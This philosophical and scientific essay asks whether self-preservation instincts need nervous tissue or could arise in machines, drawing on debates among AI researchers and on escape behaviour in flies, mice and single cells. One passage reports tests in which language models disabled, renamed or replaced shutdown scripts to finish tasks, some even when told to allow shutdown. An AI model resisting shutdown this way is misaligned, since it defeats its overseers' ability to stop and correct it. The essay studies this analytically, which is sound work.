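# Whether self-preservation instincts require a biological substrate or can arise in electronic systems

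## The dispute and what its terms mean

Self-preservation is any behaviour or internal regulation that tends to keep a system existing or working. Animals flee, flinch, eat and seek warmth, often without being taught. Scientists disagree about whether an electronic system could have anything similar. Some hold that evolution wired self-preservation into nervous systems as an instinct, so a silicon machine has no basis for it. Others answer that nerves and circuits are both physical systems that process information, so circuits could support whatever nerves can. The disagreement has become more pressing since researchers began to report that language models (neural networks trained to predict text and then, usually, to follow instructions and carry out tasks) sometimes interfere with attempts to switch them off.

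### The case from evolution

Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun put the sceptical case in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a short, often-quoted essay published in Scientific American in September 2019. Zador is a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory. LeCun, a computer scientist at New York University, was then also chief AI scientist at Facebook. They argued that the fear that AI will try to take over the world comes from confusing intelligence with the drive to dominate.

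They argue that intelligence, the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal, does not supply the goal. Intelligence evolved in living things because it helped them survive and reproduce, goals that are "hardwired as instincts deep in the nervous systems of even the simplest organisms". AI systems never went through natural selection, so they "did not need to evolve a survival instinct", and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set for it.

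The evidence in the essay is mostly about dominance. Female Asian elephants are among the most intelligent animals and live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies. Orangutans live largely alone, and the females do not seek dominance. Zador and LeCun suggest that dominance-seeking is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence. These examples are fair evidence for separating intelligence from the wish to rule, but not from the survival instinct, which Zador and LeCun say all these animals have. Their claim about survival instincts in machines rests only on the absence of natural selection. The philosophy paper *The Selfish Machine* presents their argument in the same way.

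The claim is also more modest than the essay's confident tone suggests. If AI systems did not need to evolve a survival instinct, then the ordinary way of making them does not give them one, but it does not follow that they could not have one. Zador and LeCun never mention silicon. They are willing to imagine a sentient AI, and doubt only that it would want to take over the world. If a machine's intelligence can serve any goal that people choose, people could give it the goal of staying in operation.

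LeCun came close to granting this in the online discussion that followed, which Ben Pace reproduced in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had objected that a robot built only to fetch coffee would have a reason to stop people switching it off, even with "no built-in survival instinct". LeCun answered that once the robot has brought the coffee "its self-preservation instinct disappears". He may have been borrowing his opponents' vocabulary, but he did not reply that a robot could have no such instinct. He added that one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a super-intelligent machine open-ended objectives without safeguards, which implies that such a machine could be built.

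More recently, the philosopher Maarten Boudry has defended much the same position. *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don’t)* (Boudry, 2026) disputes the science-fiction picture of machines that develop a humanlike drive to survive, and says that we should not expect such instincts in AI. A reply to a reader beneath the essay, in the Human Progress newsletter, gives an exception. Self-preservation is the default for creatures shaped by natural selection because survival and reproduction are "the scoreboard", but a drone or an AI system has no such motivational architecture "unless we deliberately build or evolve it". Including "evolve" is a large concession, because it allows that machines might acquire the instinct in roughly the way animals did.

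LeCun's conclusion has not changed since 2019, though he now supports it partly on other grounds. He told Fortune that he has "zero concerns" about human extinction, as Forlini (2026) reported in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. An article about that interview on the French site Developpez, *Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte*, paraphrased his older argument that domination is a biological trait of human evolution and not a result of intelligence. But in a lecture at Sciences Po in Paris in September 2026, he argued instead that language models are very limited and offer no viable path to humanlike intelligence, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026). This newer argument is about what present systems can do and does not depend on any conclusion about instincts.

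Zador has been less explicit. In an interview with Middlebrooks (2024), he listed three large questions on which AI might learn from biology and called alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, "in some sense, the most fundamental". This is in slight tension with the essay's suggestion that intelligence will serve whatever goals we set, since alignment is a hard problem only if setting the goals is hard, though he was not retracting the essay.

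### From "absent by default" to "impossible"

A stronger argument would settle the matter if it worked. It runs:

1. Self-preservation is an instinct.
2. Only natural selection produces instincts.
3. Instincts can exist only in nervous tissue.
4. Electronic systems have neither a history of natural selection nor nervous tissue.
5. Therefore electronic systems cannot have self-preservation.

Zador and LeCun supply the material for premises 1 to 3, but the word "only" is not theirs, and the conclusion needs it.

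Either premise 2 or premise 3, combined with premises 1 and 4, is supposed to establish the conclusion, so a critic has to defeat both. But premise 4 describes electronic systems as they are, while the conclusion is about what they could ever be. The argument from premise 3 extends easily to future systems, because a device made wholly of transistors will never contain nerve cells. The argument from premise 2 does not extend as easily, because someone could set up a population of programs, let them copy themselves with errors, and keep whichever copies last longest. To get from "has not evolved" to "cannot have the instinct", a defender of premise 2 would have to explain why no such process could ever count as natural selection.

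Premise 1 could mean that all self-preservation is instinctive, or only that some of it is. If it means only some, the argument rules out a self-preservation instinct in machines but not other forms of self-preservation.

Any one of three claims can support a conclusion like 5, and people who seem to agree often hold different ones. The *evolution claim*, which narrows premise 2 to self-preservation, is that only a history of natural selection gives a system a self-preservation instinct. The *nervous-system claim*, which narrows premise 3 to self-preservation, is that such an instinct can exist only in nervous tissue. The *living-organisation claim*, which is not among the premises, is that only a system that must continually produce and repair itself can have self-preservation of its own.

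The systems theorist Francis Heylighen gives a plain version of the living-organisation claim in *Why LLMs are Not Sentient* (2026). He points out that an organism dies if it stops obtaining energy, repairing damage and regrowing its tissues, so some states are good for it and others bad. Nothing is good or bad in that way for a system whose existence does not depend on what it does. The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo similarly says in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) that an AI that cared about its survival would need a body that maintains itself, but he calls an artificial version "not inconceivable". The claim therefore rules out self-preservation instincts in today's chatbots, but not in every possible machine.

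The claims differ most clearly on cases that have some of an animal's usual features but lack others. Each claim is about a necessary condition, so failing the condition would rule out the instinct, but meeting it would not show that the instinct is present.

| Case | Evolution claim | Nervous-system claim | Living-organisation claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bacterium | leaves open | excludes | leaves open |
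| A rabbit that came together by pure accident, with no ancestors | excludes | leaves open | leaves open |
| A program that evolved among competing programs | leaves open, if such selection counts as natural | excludes | excludes, unless the program must also produce and repair itself |
| A robot that engineers designed and that must rebuild its own parts to keep going | excludes | excludes | leaves open |

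Of the three claims, only the nervous-system claim is about the *substrate*, the physical material in which a process runs. The evolution claim is about a system's past, and the living-organisation claim is about how its parts depend on one another. Someone who accepts either of those but rejects the nervous-system claim would not rule out self-preservation instincts in a system just because it is made of silicon.

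The opposing argument is that nerve cells and electronic circuits are both physical systems that process information, and that a state is self-preserving because of how it relates to inputs, outputs and other states, whatever the states are made of. On this view, an electronic system could have any self-preserving organisation that nervous tissue can have.

### What counts as an instinct

An instinct, here, is a disposition that is present without individual learning, is set off by particular conditions, and is not reasoned out from some further goal. A young rabbit that bolts from the first fox it ever meets shows all three features. It has had no practice, it responds to something specific, and it does not work out that being eaten would interfere with its plans. (Biologists and philosophers quarrel over whether "innate" picks out a single property; the definition needs only the rough contrast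 with what an individual learns.)

The definition deliberately mentions neither ancestry nor nerves. If "instinct" meant "behavioural product of biological evolution", no machine that people designed could have one. The conclusion of the numbered argument would then be true by definition, and we would learn nothing about machines from it. An engineer could build a robot that, from the moment it is first switched on, backs away from flames, guards its battery and hides from anyone who might take it apart. Under the evolutionary definition we would have to call this something other than instinct, but the robot would behave the same way. A definition that required nerve cells would have the same problem.

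The neutral wording favours machines in one respect, since it lets a designed disposition qualify. But each of the three claims could still be true or false, and the wording excludes much of what people now call instinct in AI. Russell himself now uses the word freely. At the Hindustan Times Leadership Summit he said that current AI systems have a "very strong self-preservation instinct", as Hindustan Times reported in *AI that learns from humans is picking up our survival instinct*. He explained that developers train these systems to imitate people, who want to stay alive, so the systems are likely to end up with the same objective. This explanation doesn't involve nerves, and it involves evolution only indirectly.

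Whether that disposition is an instinct in the sense just defined depends on what counts as individual learning for a language model. One can say that the model learned the disposition from text, in which case it is not an instinct. One can also say that training is how the model comes into being, so every running copy has the disposition from the start, much as a rabbit has its fear of foxes. Biologists have never had to decide this, because evolution and individual learning are easy enough to tell apart in animals. The two kinds of process are not easy to tell apart in a trained network, and I do not think the word "instinct" can settle the question.

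### Four things that go by the name of self-preservation

*Internal regulation*, which biologists call homeostasis, keeps an internal quantity, such as temperature or energy, within the range the system needs. A *protective reflex* is a fixed response to a particular signal of danger, and it stops when the signal stops. A *standing drive*, which is harder to define, is a lasting disposition to favour whatever keeps the system going, across many kinds of threat and by many means. It competes with the system's other drives even when there is no threat. A *reasoned goal* is one that a system adopts because it predicts that it could not achieve another goal if it stopped operating.

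A thermostat is the usual example of regulation, but it is a poor example of self-preservation because it regulates the temperature of a room and would work just as well in a colder one. If the same circuit were wired to cool its own casing before heat destroyed the device, that would be internal regulation of the self-preserving sort. The mechanism would be almost the same, but it would now regulate a condition the device needs to keep working.

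The example of the robot vacuum cleaner comes from Peter J. Marshall, a professor of psychology and neuroscience, whose argument appears in Digi24's *De ce refuză unele modele de inteligență artificială să fie oprite?* When its battery runs low, the vacuum returns to its charger, recharges and goes back to work, because its designers built it to. This behaviour is a protective reflex that also regulates the machine's energy. It meets the definition of an instinct too, because the vacuum did not learn it, a low battery triggers it, and it requires no reasoning. That is a problem for the numbered argument. A sceptic can reply that this behaviour is too minimal to be what anyone meant by an instinct. That is a fair reply, but it means the dispute is about standing drives, and premise 1 should be stated in those terms.

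Marshall observes that even when nothing is chasing a rabbit, it is breathing, digesting, controlling its temperature, repairing tissue and fighting infection. The lining of its gut rebuilds itself every few days from the food it absorbs. The reflex to flee a fox is one visible part of a constant drive that rests on all this regulation. On the evolution claim, Marshall adds that natural selection is a historical process in which traits that help survival and reproduction become more common over generations, and that it doesn't instruct any individual rabbit to stay alive. Selection can explain why rabbits run, but a particular rabbit runs because of something in its body now. One can ask whether a machine could have a counterpart to this bodily cause without first asking where the counterpart came from.

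Another case is a program that avoids being switched off so that it can finish a task. In the tests that Marshall describes, researchers gave language models a series of simple mathematical problems and warned them partway through that going on to the next would shut down the computing environment. The shutdown went ahead in some runs, but in others the model moved or renamed the shutdown script, changed its permissions or replaced it with something harmless, and carried on with the problems. If the unfinished task drives this behaviour, the behaviour is a reasoned goal and falls outside the definition of instinct. Researchers can test this by removing the reason to resist. In one experiment, the resistance vanished once they told the agent that allowing shutdown took priority over the task. In another, much larger experiment, some resistance remained despite that instruction. Nobody yet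 knows why, so it is unclear whether all such resistance is a reasoned goal.

Much of the public argument doesn't distinguish between these kinds. Quanta's reporter asked Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, whether Claude, Anthropic's language model, has a survival instinct. He answered that any sufficiently intelligent agent will realise that it needs to survive to achieve the goals people gave it. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, makes the same case in a note quoted in Talking Points Memo's *An Important Note on Silicon Valley AI Models (LLMs)*. He argues that nobody gives the system a survival goal, but staying in operation helps it achieve almost any other goal. Both describe a reasoned goal. Di Paolo, by contrast, means a standing drive when he says that a system which intrinsically cared would put existing ahead of completing anyone's goals.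 Di Paolo and Hinton can disagree about the word "survive" while making compatible predictions about what a given program will do.

### Behaviour and feeling

Whether a system acts to preserve itself is a separate question from whether it feels anything. A robot vacuum cleaner protects its battery, but hardly anyone supposes that it fears running out of power. Zador and LeCun imagine the opposite, a sentient AI with no urge to look after itself at the expense of people. That idea is logically consistent, though such an AI may turn out to be impossible.

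Some researchers think self-preservation and feelings are connected. Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio, of the University of Southern California, hold that feelings arise from the need to survive, as Science News reported in *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*. In their view, feelings signal that something needs repair, so a robot has no need for them as long as people keep its wires connected and its temperature suitable, because it doesn't have to protect itself. They also think engineers could give a machine a sense of its own vulnerability. Their proposal concerns what feelings are for and does not imply that every protective response comes with a feeling.

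Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, argues in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. He also challenges the assumption that computation is enough for it. If he is right, a conventional computer will never feel fear, but it could still carry out every protective behaviour on the list above.

Heylighen moves from one question to the other too quickly. He argues that present AI systems do not produce and maintain themselves, so they are not sentient, and so worries about their rebelling against humanity are misplaced. The inference about sentience may well be sound, but the one about rebellion also assumes that a system must have feelings, or at least a stake in its own existence, before it will resist anyone. A program can disable a shutdown script to finish a list of sums without having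 either.

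## How living things protect themselves, with and without nerves

Biologists can test whether self-preservation instincts require a nervous system by studying the many organisms that have none. If any of these organisms have such instincts, a nervous system isn't required. Escape from a looming shadow, one of the best-understood self-preservation instincts in animals, provides a clear case for comparison. An attacking predator casts a growing image on its prey's eye, and many animals flee from a rapidly expanding dark shape even if they have never met a predator. Neuroscientists have traced this response from eye to muscle in the fruit fly and through much of the midbrain in the mouse.

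### The fruit fly's jump

Signals from the fly's eye pass through several layers of neurons before reaching two types of cell that respond to looming, LC4 and LPLC2. According to *The Drosophila escape motor circuit shows differential vulnerability to aging*, LC4 cells signal the speed of the approaching image and LPLC2 cells signal its size. Together they supply 98.5% of the direct connections from the fly's visual centres to a neuron called the giant fibre. When researchers genetically engineer LC4 cells to respond to light and then illuminate them, the giant fibre fires and the fly makes a fast escape, even with no predator in sight.

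Each side of the brain has about 100 LPLC2 cells. Each cell covers a small patch of the visual field and fires most strongly when dark edges spread outwards from the patch's centre in all four directions at once, as they do when something is coming straight at the fly. The fly has only two giant fibres, one on each side. Their thick axons (the long extensions that carry a neuron's signals) run down to the nerve cord in the thorax, where they excite the motor neuron of the jump muscle. *Organization of circuits linking descending input to motor output* explains that a single electrical impulse in the pair is enough to make the middle legs shoot out straight and the wings tuck in against the body.

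A fly's fast take-off lasts less than 7 milliseconds, from the first wing movement until the feet leave the ground. Flies also have a slower, steadier take-off, in which they raise their wings first. When an approaching object fills about 40 degrees of the fly's view, the giant fibre neuron fires and the fly makes the fast take-off.

Chai, Morrow and colleagues tested what the giant fibres contribute in *Shorter-duration escapes driven by Drosophila giant interneurons promote survival during predation* (2025). They bred flies whose giant fibres carried an extra potassium channel that stopped them firing. Fewer of these flies took off from a virtual looming object, and those that did almost always used the slow take-off. In repeated eight-hour trials, the researchers put 200 flies, half of them with silenced fibres, into a chamber with ten wild-caught damselflies. The damselflies ate more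 of the silenced flies. In filmed attacks, the silenced flies escaped about half as often as the others, although the researchers analysed only 31 attacks. The silenced flies began to react to the virtual objects just as early as normal flies, so the giant fibres seem to save flies by shortening the take-off rather than by making them notice danger sooner.

The fly's survival instinct is spread across several parts of this system. Without the giant fibre, many flies can still take off using other pathways. The effect of some looming-sensitive cells also depends on what the fly is doing. Activating the neurons DNp07 and DNp10, for example, makes a standing fly take off and a flying fly land, according to *Visual motion sensitivity in descending neurons in the hoverfly*.

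### The mouse's threshold

When a dark disc expands on a screen above them, mice run for shelter or freeze, sometimes within 250 milliseconds, according to *The neural circuits of innate fear*. Cells in the retina connect directly to the superior colliculus, a structure in the midbrain. The colliculus connects to the periaqueductal grey, the tissue around the midbrain's central fluid channel. *Threat history controls flexible escape behavior in mice* reports that activity in the colliculus rises with the strength of the threat, and that neurons in the upper (dorsal) part of the grey start an escape when this input drives them past a threshold.

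Researchers can also trigger defensive behaviour in mice when there is no threat. In *Processing of visually evoked innate fear by a non-canonical thalamic pathway*, light pulses delivered to one group of neurons in the colliculus made exploring mice freeze after about 0.9 seconds and stay frozen for 20 to 150 seconds. Whether a mouse freezes or runs depends partly on which cells carry the signal onwards. In *Divergent midbrain circuits orchestrate escape and freezing responses to looming stimuli*, Shang, Chen and colleagues (2018) found that one group of neurons in the colliculus leads to freezing and another to escape.

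Stempel, Evans and colleagues (2024) found, in *Tonically active GABAergic neurons in the dorsal periaqueductal gray control instinctive escape*, that inhibitory neurons in the dorsal periaqueductal gray restrain the excitatory neurons that drive escape. The inhibitory neurons fire steadily, about five times a second in slices of brain tissue, even when drugs block all the signals reaching them. When the researchers used light to activate these neurons just as a threat appeared, the probability of escape fell from 88% to 13%. When they suppressed the same neurons during a faint threat that mice usually ignored, the probability rose from 28% to 78%. Activating the neurons in the middle of a run often made the mouse stop before it reached the shelter, and suppressing them often made it overshoot. Neither treatment changed how fast the mice moved while exploring.

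So other parts of the brain can adjust this instinct. A group of inhibitory neurons in the thalamus has a similar effect. In *Flexible inhibitory control of visually evoked defensive behavior*, suppressing them raised the escape rate for a faint looming disc from 37% to 82%. Mice can also learn not to flee from looming discs.

In all these experiments, the researchers changed the behaviour by changing only how strongly certain cells fired. That makes it plausible that the instinct depends on how signals compare with a threshold and where they go next. But every experiment took place inside a nervous system, so none can show whether a different material would work as well.

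### How genes build an escape circuit

A mouse that has never seen a hawk can flee from one because of the way its brain grew. Zador (2019) argues in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* that most animal behaviour comes from wiring laid down by the genome rather than from clever learning. For example, closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of very different lengths and shapes, and pups raised by a mother of another species still dig burrows like those of their biological parents.

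Zador shows that the genome is too small to specify every connection in a large brain. The human genome has about 3 × 10⁹ nucleotides. There are four kinds, so each can carry two bits, for a total of about 6 × 10⁹ bits, or less than a gigabyte. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, each with more than 1,000 connections, so there are at least 10¹⁴ connections to specify. Picking out one target among 10¹¹ neurons takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits, so a full list would need about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. Zador describes the genome as at least six orders of magnitude too small. That slightly overstates the ratio, which is about 600,000, but the difference doesn't affect the conclusion.

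The limit does not apply to very small nervous systems. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections. By the same arithmetic, a complete list would take only about 58,000 bits, or 7 kilobytes, and worms of the same inbred strain do have largely the same wiring. Larger animals need a shorter description, and Zador proposes that their genomes specify rules for growing a brain. A single rule, such as "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours", could wire up a grid of any size, and real brains seem to repeat standard modules many times. He calls the genome's limited capacity to specify a brain the "genomic bottleneck". A follow-up, *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, models it as compression that loses detail but keeps the most useful patterns.

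The fly's escape circuit contains an example of such a rule. *Molecular gradients shape synaptic specificity of a visuomotor transformation* (Dombrovski, Zang and colleagues, 2025) examines why flies make more fast take-offs when a threat comes from above. LPLC2 cells that cover the upper part of the fly's view make more connections with the giant fibre than those that cover the lower part. They also carry more Dpr13, a surface protein that binds to the protein DIP-ε on the giant fibre. When the researchers removed DIP-ε, the overlap between the LPLC2 cells and the giant fibre fell about tenfold, and the flies made far fewer fast take-offs. When they raised Dpr13 in all the LPLC2 cells, the cells that had started with the least were affected most, and the flies responded about equally to threats from above and from the side.

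Flies with no Dpr13 kept a normal overlap, probably because LPLC2 cells make four related proteins that also bind DIP-ε. Yet these flies lost the preference for threats from above, mainly because they made more fast take-offs in response to lower threats. The researchers do not know why, but they suggest that differences in Dpr13 between cells may matter more than the absolute amount.

None of these steps involves a representation of predators or of survival. One protein sticks to another, more protein leads to more connections, and the finished fly jumps when a shadow grows. If an animal can have a survival instinct without containing any instruction to survive, the lack of such an instruction in a machine's design does not show that the machine lacks the instinct.

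### The quarrel over innateness

People have long disputed whether behaviour like this should be called "innate". Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen, who founded the modern study of animal behaviour in the 1930s, treated instincts as inherited patterns of behaviour that animals don't have to learn. In one well-known experiment, they pulled a cardboard shape over the heads of young birds. The shape looked like a hawk when it moved in one direction and like a goose in the other, and the birds showed more alarm when it looked like a hawk.

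The American psychologist Daniel Lehrman attacked this way of thinking in 1953. He argued that raising an animal in isolation removes some kinds of experience but never all of them. The animal still moves, senses its own body and develops in a particular environment, any of which might contribute to the behaviour. Calling the behaviour innate rules out one particular kind of learning as the cause but doesn't explain what did cause it. Later work on the hawk experiment illustrated his point. Wolfgang Schleidt found in 1961 that turkeys were most alarmed by whichever shape they had seen least often, so the original birds may have grown used to geese. Lorenz replied to Lehrman that behaviour which fits an animal's surroundings so well must draw on information that either the individual acquired or its ancestors' evolution supplied.

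Both men had a point. Lehrman was right that genes do not contain finished behaviour, and the work on fly proteins provides the kind of developmental explanation he asked for. But his criticism does not change the fact that some animals respond properly to a danger the first time they meet it, which is all that "instinct" has to mean here. Zador himself accepts that there is no sharp line between innate and learned behaviour. For instance, a young rat's brain begins to map space the first time the rat explores outside the nest, but what goes into the map depends on where the rat goes.

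### Bacteria that swim away from harm

The simplest organisms have no nervous systems, but many of them protect themselves. In their essay, however, Zador and LeCun placed survival instincts in the nervous systems of "even the simplest organisms".

The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims by rotating several long filaments. When its motors turn anticlockwise, the filaments form a bundle and push the cell forwards in a fairly straight run. When some motors turn clockwise, the bundle comes apart and the cell tumbles, then sets off in a new direction. According to *Conformational Spread in the Flagellar Motor Switch*, a single reversed motor can be enough to cause a tumble. The bacterium cannot steer, but it changes how often it tumbles in response to chemicals in the water, a process called chemotaxis.

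*Quantitative Modeling of Escherichia coli Chemotactic Motion* describes the chain of events. When a receptor in the cell membrane binds a repellent from outside, an attached enzyme, CheA, adds phosphate groups to itself faster. CheA passes these phosphates to a small protein, CheY, which drifts to the motors. There it makes the motors more likely to rotate clockwise, and so makes the cell more likely to tumble. Another enzyme, CheZ, removes the phosphate from CheY, so the signal does not last. Attractants have the opposite effect on CheA, so the cell keeps running.

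Adaptation keeps a cell from tumbling for as long as it detects a repellent, which would leave it making little progress away. *Multistep Signaling in Nature* explains that CheA also passes phosphate to a protein called CheB, which removes small chemical tags (methyl groups) from the receptors, while CheR puts them back. Receptors with fewer tags stimulate CheA less. After a rise in repellent, CheB therefore gradually brings CheA's activity back down, and the cell returns to its usual rate of tumbling even though the repellent is still there. The tags act as a short memory that lets the cell respond to whether conditions are getting better or worse. According to *An Agent-Based Model of Signal Transduction in Bacterial Chemotaxis*, the cell can detect a change of about one part in a thousand in the fraction of its receptors that are occupied.

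A bacterium heading towards a repellent soon tumbles, while one heading away keeps going for longer, so over many runs the cell drifts away from the harmful chemical. This is self-preservation, though of a narrow kind, because the bacterium responds to particular molecules and will not flee a poison that none of its receptors detect. But a fly also responds to signs of danger rather than to danger itself, as when it jumps away from a picture on a screen.

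### A single cell with several defences

Most larger single cells that move have an emergency response separate from their ordinary swimming, and they usually trigger it with action potentials, the same kind of rapid electrical pulse that neurons use, according to *Origins of eukaryotic excitability*. When the pond organism *Paramecium* bumps into something, it backs up and turns. A stronger stimulus changes the voltage across its membrane more and makes it back up for longer, as *Integrative Neuroscience of Paramecium, a “Swimming Neuron”* describes.

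The most elaborate case is *Stentor roeseli*, a trumpet-shaped cell just visible to the naked eye. It anchors itself to pond debris with mucus and beats its cilia (tiny hairs) to draw in food. In 1906 the zoologist Herbert Spencer Jennings reported that when he kept disturbing one with a stream of coloured powder, it bent away, then changed the beat of its cilia, then contracted towards its anchor, and finally let go and swam off.

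For decades, specialists thought Jennings had been wrong. In 1967 two researchers tried to repeat his work but could not obtain *Stentor roeseli*, so they used *S. coeruleus*, a related species that much prefers to swim freely. It swam away as soon as they disturbed it, and they concluded that his results did not hold up.

Dexter, Prabakaran and Gunawardena (2019), in *A complex hierarchy of avoidance behaviours in a single-cell eukaryote*, went back to the correct species. Jennings's powder rarely made the cells react, so they switched to tiny plastic beads in a sodium azide solution, which did, and filmed the results. All 44 cells that let go of their anchors had contracted first, and 30 had also bent away or changed the beat of their cilia. In 40 of the 44 cells that showed both a contraction and one of these milder responses, the milder response came first.

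The order was only a tendency. Few cells went through the whole sequence, and individuals varied a great deal. The statistics also call for some caution. The 44 out of 44 result was tested against the assumption that a cell contracts in half of all trials by chance, and there is no particular reason to expect that figure. The 40 out of 44 result is better evidence of an order, but bending and changes in the cilia also made up nine of the ten responses that the researchers saw before they applied any beads, so these milder responses may come first partly because they are common anyway. Because the researchers timed each pulse by watching the cell, they could not match individual responses to individual pulses.

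Dexter and colleagues found that, in the last step, the share of cells still attached after *k* contractions closely followed (1 − *p*)ᵏ, with *p* equal to 0.50. Surprisingly, a cell was as likely to let go as to stay after each contraction, however many times it had already contracted. A later review, *Perspectives on Principles of Cellular Behavior from the Biophysics of Protists*, also describes *Stentor* as avoiding irritants in a sequence, but notes that nobody yet understands in detail how single cells carry out such processes.

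### Danger without fear

Jennings remarked that if an amoeba were the size of a large animal, people would readily credit it with pleasure, pain and hunger. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux, who spent much of his career studying how rats' brains respond to threats, thinks scientists make a similar mistake about animals with brains. People often credited him with discovering a "fear centre" in the amygdala, a small structure deep in the brain, but he rejects that label in *As soon as there was life, there was danger* (LeDoux, 2022). He argues that the amygdala is part of a defensive *survival circuit*, which detects threats and triggers both defensive behaviour and the bodily changes that support it. Fear, in his view, is a conscious experience that circuits in the cortex produce from memory, an interpretation of the situation and the survival circuit's activity.

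His evidence comes mostly from people, since they can report what they feel. When researchers flash a threatening picture too briefly for people to notice, the amygdala and the body respond, but people report no fear. Some patients with damage to the amygdala can still have emotional experiences. So the defensive response and the feeling can occur separately, at least in humans.

LeDoux also considers bacteria and other single cells, which approach what is useful to them and avoid what harms them. The capacity to detect danger and respond to it is therefore probably older than nervous systems and perhaps as old as life. Every organism has to obtain energy, balance its fluids, defend itself and reproduce, but how it does so depends on the body its species evolved. Some mammals flee by running, others by swimming or flying. LeDoux does not suppose that animals inherited their particular defences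 from bacteria. A bacterium that tumbles away from a toxin is also defending itself, but he sees no reason to think that it is afraid.

Some researchers dispute LeDoux's account of fear, holding that structures below the cortex produce the feeling as well as the behaviour, in both animals and people. *The hatching of consciousness* points out that the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith dates simple forms of experience to hundreds of millions of years ago, whereas LeDoux's story of consciousness begins in earnest with modern humans. Lundh (2026), in *The Four Realms of Existence. A New Theory of Being Human*, questions where feelings fit into LeDoux's scheme at all. These disagreements are about when feeling began, and they don't affect the finding that bacteria avoid toxins.

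### A reaction or an instinct?

Self-protection does not require nerves, although all the examples so far are living things. Someone who thinks instincts require a nervous system can accept this and still argue that a bacterium only reacts, and that an instinct is more than a reaction.

More than a century ago, the physiologist Jacques Loeb, a rival of Jennings, argued that the movements of single cells were *tropisms*, direct responses to outside forces, like the turning of a plant's leaves towards the light. *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells* recounts that Loeb explained many animal movements the same way. The difficulty with the reply is that once "mere reaction" covers everything a bacterium does, it tends to cover much of what animals do too.

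The bacterium's avoidance of repellents is unlearned, has a specific trigger and involves no reasoning, so it meets the definition of an instinct. Anyone who denies this has to name a further requirement that the bacterium fails to meet. Complexity is a poor candidate, because a single nerve impulse triggers the fly's fast take-off, while *Stentor* has several defences and tends to use the milder ones first. A standard of complexity high enough to exclude *Stentor* would probably exclude the fly's jump as well. Defining "instinct" to require neurons, as LeDoux does with "survival circuit", would settle only how the word is used.

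The reply is stronger if it is about standing drives, which are broader and more lasting than any single response. A mouse has something like a standing drive, because whether it runs depends on how serious the threat looks, what it has learned and what else it wants. Neither a bacterium's tumble nor a fly's jump is such a drive on its own.

Single cells show the beginnings of flexible self-protection. In *E. coli*, attractants and repellents act on the same enzyme in opposite directions, so a cell's response to food can offset its response to a toxin. Dexter and colleagues suggest that *Stentor* tries its milder defences first because letting go means giving up a good feeding place, though they admit this is speculation. None of these studies tested whether a single cell protects itself as flexibly as a mouse does across a wide range of threats, and it seems unlikely that one would.

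Perhaps, then, only animals with brains have evolved standing drives in the full sense. That would not show that such drives require a nervous system, since it might only reflect how useful nerves are for coordinating a large body quickly. To show that they do, someone would have to identify a property that a standing drive needs and that only nervous tissue can supply. Electrical impulses don't qualify, because *Paramecium* and *Stentor* produce them without neurons.

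## The argument that nerves and circuits both process information

The usual reply to the nervous-system claim is that nerves and transistors both process information. That version is too quick. In full, the argument runs:

1. An instinct is a pattern of detecting something, weighing it and responding to it.
2. In animals, physical states that encode information carry out this pattern.
3. Transistors can carry out the same pattern.
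4. Therefore transistors can carry out an instinct, including one for self-preservation.

Premise 1 is a modest form of *functionalism*, the view that a mental state or process is defined by what it does, whatever it is made of. Functionalism about consciousness is contentious because many people think a feeling is more than its causes and effects. Applied to instincts, functionalism is a much weaker claim, because a circuit built with the right wiring could meet the definition of an instinct. The weighing can be slight, as in the fly's jump, or extensive, as when a mouse uses what it has learned about a threat.

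Premise 3 needs the most support, and some of it is mathematical. As Seth recounts, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts showed in 1943 that circuits of highly simplified artificial neurons can carry out any combination of certain logical operations. A digital computer with enough storage can run any algorithm. So if the rule that makes a mouse run from a growing shadow is an algorithm, a computer can follow it. Seth adds that not every process is an algorithm. For example, computers can only approximate quantities that vary continuously or processes with a random element. But an approximation is probably good enough for an escape response, because mice themselves sometimes ignore a clear threat.

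A standard simplified model of a single neuron makes the same point without a digital computer. The neuron's membrane stores electric charge and slowly leaks it, so the voltage *V* across it (measured from its resting level) follows the equation

C dV/dt = −V/R + I

where *I* is the incoming current, *C* is the membrane's capacity to store charge and *R* is its resistance to leakage. The neuron fires when *V* reaches a threshold. A weak or brief input leaks away before then, while strong inputs, or several in quick succession, add up and make it fire. The leak takes a characteristic time, *R* × *C*. For a membrane with a capacitance of 100 picofarads and a resistance of 200 megaohms, that is 20 milliseconds.

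A one-microfarad capacitor wired to a 20-kilohm resistor also has a characteristic time of 20 milliseconds. It needs ten thousand times as much current to reach the same voltage, but it obeys the same equation, and a transistor switch can supply the threshold. As far as the model is accurate, the neuron and the circuit weigh their inputs in the same way. One of the main objections to the argument is that the model leaves out something important.

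### What "code" means in genes, nerves and memory chips

The word "encode" in premise 2 can mean several things, but in genetics it has a narrow meaning. A cell reads a gene three letters at a time, and each triplet either specifies one of 20 standard amino acids or marks the end of the protein. GAG specifies glutamic acid, and GTG specifies valine. Small adaptor molecules make the connection, each recognising particular triplets at one end and carrying an amino acid at the other. No triplet specifies a behaviour such as fleeing from hawks. The gene for Dpr13, a protein that helps wire the fly's escape circuit, encodes only the protein, whose effects on the circuit and on behaviour depend on what it sticks to.

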